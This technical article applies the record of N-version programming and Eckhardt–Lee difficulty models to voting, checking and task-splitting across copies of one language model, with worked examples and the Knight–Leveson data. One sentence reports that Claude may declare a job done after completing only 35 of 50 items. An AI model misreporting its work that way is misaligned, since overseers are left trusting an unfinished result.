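# Correlated failures across copies of one model and the record of N-version programming

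## Redundancy, separate development and isolated copies of a model

N-version programming is a technique for keeping a computer system working when its software contains mistakes. Several teams write programs from one specification without talking to each other, the system runs all of the programs on every input, and a vote among the outputs decides what the system does. Designers have used diverse software of this general kind in Airbus airliners and railway signalling. The technique helps only if the programs fail on different inputs, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about the extent to which they do. The same question now applies to AI language models, whose developers run dozens or hundreds of copies of one model on a single job, give each copy its own text to work from, and count on some copies to catch the mistakes of others.

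### Copying hardware and copying software

Engineers often have three identical hardware units do the same job because parts wear out separately. The system uses whichever output at least two units agree on, so it still works if one unit fails. Suppose each unit has a probability p of failing during a flight, and the failures are statistically independent, meaning that one unit's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Exactly two units then fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million.

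All of the gain from redundancy depends on parts failing independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a survey of the probability theory, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note that with independent failures, engineers could build arbitrarily reliable systems from unreliable parts. They regard such statements as "largely mathematical curiosities", because complete independence hardly ever occurs. Three hardware units may share a power line or a hot cabinet, for example. Still, wear is local enough to each unit that redundant hardware has a long record of working.

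Software fails because of mistakes people made in designing and writing it, not because it wears out. A program that fails on an input will fail again under exactly the same circumstances until somebody removes the mistake. Three copies of the program on three computers will therefore all give the same wrong output, and a vote among them will not reveal the error.

Running identical copies of a program can help when the copies are in slightly different situations. Littlewood and colleagues cite Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely coupled machines and survived 82% of software failures. Many of those failures occurred only when the operating system was in a particular state, and the two machines were seldom in the same state. Engineers can also create such differences deliberately by giving identical copies slightly different forms of the same input, a technique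 called data diversity. Its value depends heavily on the fault. When Ammann and Knight reran failing programs on slightly altered inputs, the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%.

Showing that a single program is highly reliable takes a great deal of testing. Littlewood and colleagues consider a safety system that acts only on occasional demands, such as one that shuts down a reactor. They calculate that, for 99% confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, testers must observe about 4,600 demands without a failure. For one in ten thousand, they need 46,000. Regulators of civil aircraft want catastrophic failures of flight control to be rarer than one in a billion hours, which no feasible test can demonstrate. Separate versions were attractive because two programs that each fail once in ten thousand demands would, if their failures were independent, fail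 together once in a hundred million.

### Separate teams and a vote

*N-version programming* (Chen and Avizienis, 1978) proposed a software counterpart to triplicated hardware. Separate teams each write a complete program, or version, from the same specification. All versions then run on each input, and a decision function compares their outputs and passes on the majority value if there is one. The idea predates electronics. Charles Babbage recommended using two human computers for a calculation.

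Project managers can let the teams work as they choose and hope that they make different mistakes, or they can require each team to use different languages, tools or methods, which is called forced diversity. Neither approach separates the teams completely, because they all read the same specification, and if one team finds an error in it, the correction goes to every team.

In the first trial, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Chen picked four of sixteen programs, added three that "the authors" had written, and ran the seven on 32 inputs. Groups of three failed on a tenth of the inputs on average, but nobody tested whether the failures were independent.

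Algirdas Avizienis later described the "fundamental conjecture" of the method as the claim that independent programming efforts would make similar errors in two or more versions improbable. "Independent" can mean that the teams worked apart or that the failures are statistically independent. A manager can arrange for teams to work apart, but only measurement can establish statistical independence. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, distinguishes the two assumptions. The weaker one is that separate development produces different faults and so makes failing together less likely. The much stronger one is that the probability of two programs A and B failing together is the product of their separate failure probabilities, P(A) × P(B).

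In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the stronger assumption, that separately developed programs fail independently, on 27 programs. They rejected it because the programs failed together more often than independence would predict. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with programs from AI coding agents and also found more joint failures than independence would predict.

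### Different faults, same failure

A failure is a wrong output on a particular input. A fault is the flaw that causes it, in a program or in what a model has learned. Littlewood and colleagues connect the two by imagining the set of all inputs a program could receive, with a mark on each one where it fails. Fixing a fault removes the marks from some of these inputs. For reliability purposes, that group of inputs is the fault, and its size is the probability that an input in real use belongs to it. Knowing what the programmer misunderstood usually gives little idea of how big the group is.

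A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. If the outputs match, the versions have given an identical wrong answer, and comparing them does not detect the failure.

This can happen without any shared mistake, as in a toy case where three programs report the number of days in a given year. Program A lacks the rule that century years are ordinary, so it treats every fourth year as a leap year. Program B has the full calendar rule but stores only the last two digits of the year, and reads 00 as 2000. Program C has the century rule but lacks its exception, that years divisible by 400 are leap years.

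| Year | Correct | A | B | C | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 365 | 365 | 365 | 365 | 365 |
| 2024 | 366 | 366 | 366 | 366 | 366 |
| 1900 | 365 | 366 (wrong) | 366 (wrong) | 365 | 366 (wrong) |
| 2000 | 366 | 366 | 366 | 365 (wrong) | 366 |

A's fault comes from a gap in somebody's knowledge of the calendar, and B's comes from a storage shortcut. A reviewer comparing the two programs would find nothing in common, yet they give the same wrong answer for 1900 and outvote the one correct program.

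If the four years are equally likely, each program fails a quarter of the time. If failures were independent, A and B would fail together one time in sixteen, but they do so one time in four. Bishop measures this with a dependency factor, the actual rate of coincident failure divided by the rate expected under independence. The factor is 4 for A and B and 0 for A and C, which never fail on the same year and so do better than independent programs would. The three-program system fails one time in four, as often as each program alone.

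Now suppose that B stopped with an error message on 1900. A and B would still fail together, but the outputs would be 366, an error and 365, so there would be no majority. One critic of the 1986 experiment argued that such a case should not count against the method, since the system has given no wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a standard definition of failure is the inability to perform a required function, and that under the critic's rule anyone could make a program as reliable as they liked by having it abort every time. They are right about a system that has to keep flying an aeroplane. In a reactor that can shut down safely whenever two channels disagree, identical wrong answers are dangerous but a visible disagreement is only a nuisance, so the two are worth counting separately.

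Real programs show the same behavior as the toy example. Knight and Leveson found coincident failures caused by faults in unrelated parts of different programs, and were puzzled until they looked at what the programs were computing on those inputs. Bishop describes a case from a NASA experiment with guidance software, in which one module had to detect broken sensors so that the rest of the program could ignore them. Two versions had different faults in that module, but both faults tended to show when a sensor changed status, so the versions failed together in bursts.

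Littlewood and colleagues distinguish three levels at which versions can differ: how people made them, what the code looks like, and which inputs they fail on. N-version programming is based on the hope that versions made differently will fail on different inputs. Only the pattern of failures affects a vote, because a vote compares only outputs. Littlewood and colleagues still accept evidence about teams and code as support for a safety case, because good programs fail so rarely that their joint failures are hard to observe directly. But this evidence is indirect, and A and B in the table would have passed any inspection for variety.

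### Many copies of one model

A large language model generates text using numerical weights set during training. A copy is one running instance of the model, and all copies have the same weights. A copy's context is the text available to it while it works: the instructions, any documents, and its own output so far. An isolation scheme gives each copy only part of the problem and restricts what passes between copies.

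Usually, a lead agent splits a question into parts and writes instructions for each. (An agent here is a model that can use tools, such as web search, in a loop.) Each part goes to a worker with a fresh context, which returns its result without the reading and reasoning behind it. The lead agent then merges the results, sometimes after other fresh workers have checked them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a single agent searching step by step failed to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while a lead agent that divided the search among workers succeeded. In Anthropic's tests, the workers were copies of one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4, and the lead agent was another, Claude Opus 4.

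Speed is one reason to split work across separate contexts, and Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) adds that doing so can prevent errors. In one long context, Claude may declare a job done after 35 of 50 items, lose track of the original instructions as it summarises its own work, or favour its own findings when asked to judge them. Clean contexts also keep the steps from contaminating one another. Some designs separate contexts for security as well, so that a worker reading untrusted web pages cannot act on what it reads.

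Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature of its programming tool in which Claude writes a script that runs "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents". Several agents address the problem from what the company calls independent angles, others try to refute their findings, and the process repeats until the answers converge. The programmer Jarred Sumner used it to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust in eleven days from first commit to merge. Hundreds of agents wrote about 750,000 lines, with two agents reviewing each file, and the result passed 99.8% of the existing tests. A workflow can assign different models to different agents, but this is optional.

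Splitting a job among workers lacks the redundancy of triplicated hardware. If ten workers each answer a different tenth of a question, there are no duplicate answers to vote on, and a wrong part goes straight into the combined answer unless a checker stops it. The checker is less useful if it tends to fail on the same parts as the worker. If the worker is wrong on 10% of parts and the checker misses 10% of those errors for unrelated reasons, 1% of parts end up wrong. If the checker shares the worker's misconception every time, it misses every error and the figure stays at 10%. A mistake in the lead agent's instructions can get past both, much as a mistake in a specification reaches every programming team.

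Copies of a model also differ from older kinds of redundancy. Identical programs in identical states fail identically, and separately written versions each fail on their own fixed set of inputs. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two copies with the same context can give different answers, and a fault in the weights may show in one run and not in the next. An input's difficulty, the probability that a fresh sample fails on it, can therefore be anywhere between zero and one. A majority vote over repeated samples can correct occasional errors, but it helps much less on questions that most samples get wrong.

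Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh subagent for reviewing work because it "doesn't inherit the assumptions, context, or blind spots" of the main conversation. That is true of blind spots that arose in the conversation, but the reviewer shares any that came from training because it has the same weights. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another: its context, the software around it and the underlying model. Where these match, a bad decision by one agent is likely to be a bad decision by many. In one Anthropic trial, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. This shows that the agents made similar choices, but it is only weak evidence that they would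 fail in the same way, since a branch name is not an error. In another trial, agents were free to make anything impressive. Over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures.

Another result in the same report favours separation. Anthropic had copies of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, look for security holes in open-source software in two ways. Agents working alone, each assigned a section of code, found 21 holes. A group of 45 agents that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266, using about four times as much computation. Only 12 holes were on both lists, so the isolated agents found nine that the group missed. Changing what the agents read and where they searched changed what they missed, even though their weights were the same.

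Both shared weights and shared context can cause copies of a model to fail together. A fresh context removes errors carried over in shared text, such as a false assumption in an earlier step or a draft that the reviewer has already argued for. The copies still have the same training and usually see much of the same task wording. Voting and checking need errors to be statistically independent. How far separate contexts achieve this depends on how much of the failure comes from the earlier text and how much from the training and task wording.

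## Why separately made versions fail together: the probability models

Two teams that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for almost everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a probability model on that observation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. The model implies that, unless every input is equally hard, versions written in complete isolation will still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The same algebra applies to repeated samples from one language model, and in some ways it fits them better than it fits programmers.

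### The difficulty of an input

The model treats both the input and the program as random. The input x comes from the set of all possible inputs, according to how often each occurs in use. The program comes from an imaginary pool of all the programs that teams might write for the specification, some more likely than others. Repeated draws from this pool represent a manager hiring one team after another for the same job.

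The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program from the pool fails on input x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors, and Littlewood and colleagues use the plainer name. Their review has a small invented case with five inputs and four possible programs:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of use | 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
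| Program 1 (10% of teams) | correct | wrong | correct | wrong | correct |
| Program 2 (20% of teams) | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Program 3 (40% of teams) | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | correct |
| Program 4 (30% of teams) | correct | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
| θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Programs 1, 2 and 3 all fail on x4, and 70% of teams write one of those three, so θ(x4) is 0.7. The probability that two versions fail together follows in four steps:

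1. Average θ over the inputs, giving common inputs more weight. The result, E[θ], is the probability p that one random program fails on one random input. In the table, p is 0.0058.
2. Hold the input fixed at x and let two teams write their programs separately. Both programs fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. In use the input varies, so average again over the inputs. Two versions fail together with probability E[θ²].
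4. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p². Therefore P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability p². In the model, the probability is p² plus the variance of θ. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same on every input that occurs. Independence therefore requires all inputs to be equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. In the table, two versions fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.0000336 expected under independence.

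Step 2 assumes that the teams work in complete isolation, so for a known input, one version's failure gives no information about the other's. The dependence appears because the next input is unknown. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, which raises the chance that the other has failed too from p to p + Var(θ)/p. In the table, that chance rises from 0.6% to 64%.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, which is more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. This happens because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

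The theorem is about averages over many pairs of teams, so a particular pair can fail together less often than if their failures were independent without refuting it. Calendar programs A and C, for example, never failed on the same year. An engineer also cannot use the theorem to calculate the reliability of a new system. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ(x) for even one input would require many separately written programs, which only a few experimenters have ever had.

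### What the excess does to a vote

Eckhardt and Lee let an odd number N of versions vote, and counted a failure whenever at least m = (N + 1)/2 of them are wrong. They counted it even if the wrong outputs differ, as Knight and Leveson later did. On an input of difficulty θ, the vote fails with probability

h(θ; N) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. For three versions this is 3θ² − 2θ³, the same formula as for triplicated hardware with θ in place of p. The system's failure probability is the average of h(θ; N) over the inputs. Anyone who assumes independence does the averaging too early: they average θ first and then put the single number p into h.

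The size of the resulting mistake depends on the distribution of θ. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of it, so they made up a distribution they thought reasonable. For 98.98% of inputs, θ is 0, meaning that no program fails on them. For the rest, θ runs from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01, with each value half as common as the one before, so only one input in 100,000 has a θ of 0.10. The average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000 (p = 0.0002).

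Five of these versions with a vote fail about a hundred times less often than one version. If failures were independent, the five would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often, which would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion. Under the model, reaching that level takes 17 versions. The difference is large even though the difficulties are rather mild, with only one team in ten producing a version that fails on the hardest input.

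Another pair of their examples shows that the hardest inputs can matter more than the programs' average reliability. In one population, one input in 100,000 has a θ of 0.05 and no program fails on any other input. Nine versions are then enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion. In the other, four inputs in 100,000 have a θ of 0.05, two have 0.10 and one has 0.15. These programs fail on an average of only 5.5 inputs in a million, so they are about 37 times as reliable as those in the main example. Reaching the same target still takes 21 versions, compared with 17 there, because 15% of teams fail on the hardest input rather than 10%.

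### Inputs that most versions get wrong

In all of these cases θ stayed below 0.5, and extra versions always helped. On an input that more than half of the teams get wrong, extra versions make the vote worse. As N grows, h(θ; N) goes to 0 if θ is below 0.5, goes to 1 if θ is above 0.5, and stays at one half if θ is exactly 0.5. A very large vote therefore fails on every input with θ above 0.5 and on half of those at exactly 0.5. For this reason, the failure probability in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples never falls below five in a million, however many versions vote.

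The failure probability can also fall below this floor and then rise again as versions are added. Adding versions reduces failures on inputs with θ below 0.5 and increases them on inputs with θ above 0.5. If the reductions run out while the increases continue, there is a best number of versions. In one example that number is seven, although a vote among very many versions still fails less often than a single version. In another, the failure probability falls at first and then rises until the vote is worse than one version. If the only inputs that cause failures have a θ of 0.6, adding versions raises the failure probability from the start, even if those inputs are so rare that each program is very reliable on average.

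If failures are independent, voting helps whenever p is below 0.5. Eckhardt and Lee found a condition to replace this one when difficulty varies. Voting is at least as good as a single version if, for every distance d, inputs with a θ of 0.5 − d are at least as common as inputs with a θ of 0.5 + d. Any population in which θ never goes above 0.5 meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since voting also helps in the example where seven is the best number of versions, which violates it.

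### Different methods for different versions

Eckhardt and Lee take every version from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what changes if the manager forces diversity by giving the teams two different methods, A and B. Each method then has its own pool of programs, with difficulty functions θA and θB. On a fixed input x, a program from each pool fails with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

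P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = pA pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. If the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. If the methods differ, the covariance can be negative, so versions made with forced diversity can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

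For example, suppose inputs come in two equally common types. Programs written with method A fail on 3% of the first type and 1% of the second, and programs written with method B do the reverse. Every program fails 2% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.04% of the time. In fact, two A programs fail together 0.05% of the time, while an A program and a B program do so only 0.03% of the time.

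Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from experimental data, it was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative only in a rather contrived study with deliberately planted errors. But using different methods can be useful even without negative covariance. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, so a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. Littlewood and Miller also proved that if a system keeps working as long as any one version works, dividing five versions among three equally good methods as AABBC is better than dividing them as AAABC.

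"Equally good" is a strong condition. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, an AB pair can be less reliable than an AA pair even though A and B programs tend to fail on different inputs. Two methods that are both inferior to A and B can also make the best pair if they differ enough. A manager would need detailed figures on both reliability and overlap in failures to choose well, but Littlewood and colleagues say these are usually missing.

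Diversity can even harm a majority vote. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of troublesome input. Programs written with method A always fail on kinds 1 and 2, those written with method B on kinds 1 and 3, and those written with method C on kinds 2 and 3. A vote among one program from each method fails on all three kinds, because two of the three programs are wrong on each. A vote among three method A programs fails only on kinds 1 and 2. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for allocating methods in a two-out-of-three system that avoids relying on facts nobody can check in practice.

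They also noticed that inputs and programs play matching roles in the model. If one randomly chosen program runs on two random inputs, a failure on the first raises the chance of a failure on the second, because the program is then more likely to be a poor one. In the table of four programs, a random program fails on both of two random inputs with probability 0.000046, compared with 0.000034 if the failures were independent.

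### Repeated samples from one model

The pool of possible programs is hypothetical, but a language model defines an actual probability distribution over possible answers for a given question, prompt and sampling settings. Here θ(x) is the probability that a fresh sample is wrong on question x. A researcher can estimate it by asking the question a hundred times and checking the answers.

Liu (2026) derives the result for this setting in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. Liu defines the probability of success on a question as Q = 1 − θ and assumes that calls are independent once the question, model, prompt and settings are fixed. The covariance between the correctness of two calls is then Var(Q), which equals Var(θ), and their correlation lies between 0 and 1. Repeated samples from one model therefore fail together at least as often as independent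 samples would, whereas programs written with two different methods might fail together less often.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the same lower limit of zero from a weaker assumption, that the samples are interchangeable and could continue indefinitely. Bay and Yearick also tested for dependence beyond what the difficulty of the question explains. Across five sessions with a small Llama model, the success rate on a given mathematics problem varied little more than sampling noise would explain, so Liu's assumption held well there. The assumption would not hold for copies that read each other's answers, and Liu also warns about servers that reuse hidden state between calls.

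Choosing a prompt at random for each call does not get around the limit. Liu treats a fixed distribution over prompts as one way of running the model, so θ(x) becomes an average over the prompts and the covariance is still a variance. But if one copy is deliberately given prompt A and another prompt B, Littlewood and Miller's formula applies. θA and θB then describe the same weights under different prompts, and the covariance could in principle be negative.

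A model that always gives the same answer to the same question gains nothing from voting. Each θ(x) is then 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ and two samples fail together exactly as often as one fails. In Liu's more general version, moving from one call to a vote of three changes accuracy by at most half the rate at which one of two calls is right and the other wrong. If that happens on 1% of questions, a vote of three can add at most half a percentage point.

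### A worked example

Suppose a model faces mostly easy questions and a few hard ones. On 95% of the questions θ is 0.01, and on the other 5% it is 0.8. One sample fails with probability p = 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0495. Two samples fail together with probability 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.032, or 3.2%, while independence predicts 0.25%. For a vote, count a failure whenever most of the samples are wrong:

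| Samples in the vote | Failures on easy questions | Failures on hard questions | Failures overall | Prediction under independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 4.95% | 4.95% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 89.6% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 94.2% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| 13 | almost 0 | 99.3% | 4.96% | 0.0001% |
| Very many | 0 | 100% | 5% | 0 |

Voting works best with three samples, and even then it removes less than a tenth of the failures. With 13 or more samples, the vote is wrong more often than a single sample. Someone who knew only that the model is right 95% of the time and assumed that samples fail independently would expect a vote of 13 to make errors extremely rare.

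Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives an exact formula for each step of such a curve. Two extra votes can change the outcome only if the earlier vote was as close as possible. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 therefore changes the failure probability on a question by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [θ(1 − θ)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2θ − 1).

The last factor is negative for easy questions and positive for hard ones, so adding votes steadily lowers the chance of failure on easy questions and raises it on hard ones. The changes shrink faster when θ(1 − θ) is smaller. It is 0.0099 for the easy questions in the example and 0.16 for the hard ones. Going from one vote to three removes 0.92 percentage points of failure on the easy questions and adds 0.48 on the hard ones. Going from three to five removes only 0.03 points on the easy questions, where almost no failures remain, and adds 0.23 on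 the hard ones.

Curves like this surprised AI researchers fairly recently. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, saw the accuracy of votes by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rise and then fall as they added calls, and explained it by the mixture of easy and hard questions. Eckhardt and Lee had drawn the same shape for software 39 years earlier. Chen and colleagues added a formula for the best number of calls when there are two levels of difficulty and two possible answers. If a share α of the questions is easy, and the model is right with probability a on the easy ones and b on the hard ones, then

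K* = 2 ln[(α/(1 − α)) × (2a − 1)/(1 − 2b)] / ln[b(1 − b)/(a(1 − a))].

Rounding K* to the nearest odd number gives the best number of votes. In the example, K* is about 2.5, which again gives three. The formula applies only if the first two extra votes help and the gains on easy questions shrink faster than the losses on hard ones. Chen and colleagues print one of these conditions with its inequality reversed, but the correct direction follows from the step formula.

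The accuracy of a single sample is a poor guide to what voting will do. Liu constructed five sets of questions on which a model is right 75% of the time with one call:

| Questions | As votes are added, accuracy | Accuracy of a very large vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% always right, 25% always wrong | stays the same | 75% |
| 67% always right, 33% right a quarter of the time | falls | 67% |
| 58% always right, 21% right 60% of the time, 21% right 20% of the time | falls until five votes, then rises | 79% |
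| 70% right 90% of the time, 30% right 40% of the time | rises until five votes, then falls | 70% |
| 49% always right, 51% right 51% of the time | rises very slowly | 100% |

In the last set, a vote of 101 has gained less than five of the 25 available points. Questions on which the model is almost evenly split take very many votes to settle, so a test that stopped at a few dozen could easily miss the curve's later direction. Liu also shows that some sets of questions produce curves that change direction infinitely often, though the changes add up to no more than half.

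Measuring the correlation between samples is also not enough to predict how often a vote will fail. Eckhardt and Lee objected to an earlier model, which Avizienis had co-written, because it represented all dependence with one correlation factor. In the worked example, p is 0.0495 and the correlation is 0.63. By Liu's bounds, a very large vote with those values could fail on anywhere from 1.5% to 8.4% of questions. The failure rate depends on how many questions lie on each side of θ = 0.5, which the two averages don't determine.

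Statisticians have a standard formula for converting n samples with correlation ρ into an effective number of samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the worked example, that limit is 1.6. Bay and Yearick recommend reporting the effective number, but they say it describes how precisely repeated samples measure a model's average accuracy and does not predict the result of a vote.

Two labelled calls per question can still be enough to guarantee that voting helps. Liu proves that a vote of three beats a single call if pairs of calls with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The worked example fails this test, with exactly one right answer in 3.5% of pairs and none in 3.2%, yet a vote of three still helps slightly. A set of questions that fails the test therefore needs more measurement to show whether voting helps.

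All of this assumes that a vote fails once most samples are wrong, which is true if there are only two possible answers or the system requires a strict majority. Many systems instead take the most common answer, so the result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the hard questions in the example have eight wrong answers, each with probability 0.1. The right answer, at 0.2, is the most common, and a large enough vote will almost always select it. If one wrong answer has most of the 0.8, a large vote will select that answer instead. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports losses of the second kind on hard science problems. In the terms of N-version programming, a system using this rule can survive coincident failures unless too many versions give the same wrong answer.

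### When every part must be right

Positive correlation is harmful in a vote because the vote needs some samples to be right where others are wrong. But if a lead agent splits each job among ten workers and the result is useful only if all ten parts are right, it is better for the errors to occur in the same jobs.

Suppose difficulty belongs to the job, so that all the parts of a job have the same θ, and the workers' errors are independent once the job is fixed. A job with k parts is completely right with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ, and the average over jobs is E[(1 − θ)ᵏ]. The curve (1 − θ)ᵏ is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

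E[(1 − θ)ᵏ] ≥ (1 − p)ᵏ.

The right-hand side is the chance of complete success under independence. Liu proves the inequality for two calls on one question, E[Q²] ≥ (E[Q])², and the same argument works for k parts.

In the worked example, 95% of jobs have a θ of 0.01 on every part and 5% have a θ of 0.8. With ten parts, 86% of jobs come out completely right. If the errors were independent, with the same p of 0.0495, only 60% would. The average number of wrong parts per job is 0.495 in both cases, but correlation concentrates the errors in a few jobs that were going to fail anyway.

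The probability that two parts are both right equals 1 − pA − pB + P(both fail), where pA and pB are their individual error rates. If those rates stay the same, lowering the probability that both fail lowers the probability that both are right by the same amount.

The benefit depends on hard parts occurring together in the same jobs. If every job is a random mixture of easy and hard parts, each with its own θ, a failure on one part doesn't change the probability of failure on the next. The probability of complete success is then back at 60%, even if all the workers have the same weights.

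Checking is like voting in this respect because it needs at least one of two attempts to be right. Bay and Yearick use Jensen's inequality to show that at least one of n samples is right with probability 1 − E[θⁿ], which is never more than the 1 − pⁿ expected under independence. For two samples in the worked example, the probability is 96.8%, compared with 99.75% under independence.

When a lead agent splits a job among workers and then has the work checked, the job contains both structures. If the aim is a fully correct result, it helps to have the checker fail on different inputs from the worker, but it doesn't help to have the workers fail on different jobs from one another.

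## The Knight–Leveson experiment and the dispute over it

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the difficulty figures in their examples because nobody had yet run enough separately written programs on enough inputs to measure them. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, soon supplied real data. They reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in January 1986, that 27 programs written for one specification had failed together about ten times as often as independence would predict.

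Other researchers had found the same faults in separately written programs, but none had designed a study that could test independence. In two earlier experiments with pairs of programs, the researchers assumed that any output both programs agreed on was correct, so they could not have noticed identical wrong answers. Meanwhile, some advocates of N-version programming argued that, with voting, each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

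### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The programmers were students in senior and graduate classes, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, a problem that originated at an aerospace company. The input is up to 100 points on a plane, representing radar echoes, and various parameters. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether two consecutive points are more than a given distance apart, or whether three consecutive points are too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results according to a table of ANDs and ORs to decide whether to launch an interceptor. It must output the launch decision, a 15-by-15 table, and a list of 15 intermediate results, for a total of 241 true-or-false values.

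The Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem in an earlier study with three versions and found ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them. Some programs in the earlier study had also appeared to fail only because they did arithmetic in a different order and rounded differently. Knight and Leveson therefore gave all the students a function that compares numbers to six significant digits and told them to use it for all such comparisons.

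Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Students sent questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everybody. Students could consult any reference book, on the grounds that two companies might also use the same textbook.

Each student received 15 sample inputs with correct answers for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Every program had a different set, because a common test would have removed the same faults from all of them. The test was fairly coarse, since a program that fails on one input in a thousand has an 82% chance of passing it.

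Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 values differed or if the program crashed. Six of the students' programs matched the reference program on every value for every input, so mistakes in the reference program are unlikely to explain the results. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would cover about twenty years of operation.

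### How often the programs failed together

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average program failed on 702. Most of the students had underestimated how reliable their own programs were.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The table compares the numbers with those that the programs' individual failure rates would produce if failures were independent:

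| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 242 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 73 | almost 0 |
| 6 | 32 | almost 0 |
| 7 | 12 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 2 | almost 0 |

Pairs of programs failed together about four times as often as expected. The excess was far larger for groups of three or more, which were expected to fail together on less than one input in the whole experiment but did so on 704.

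Knight and Leveson's statistical test uses only the total of 1,255. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the individual programs. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over all the programs. The probability of a coincident failure is whatever remains, Pmore = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is nPmore, and the test measures how many standard deviations the observed number K lies above it:

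z = (K − nPmore) / √(nPmore(1 − Pmore)).

A z above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level, and the actual value was 100.51. Knight and Leveson did not print the expected number of coincident failures, but K and z imply that it was about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11.2. The observed 1,255 exceeds that by 1,129, or about 100.5 standard deviations. *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives 127, calculated from the failure counts of the individual programs.

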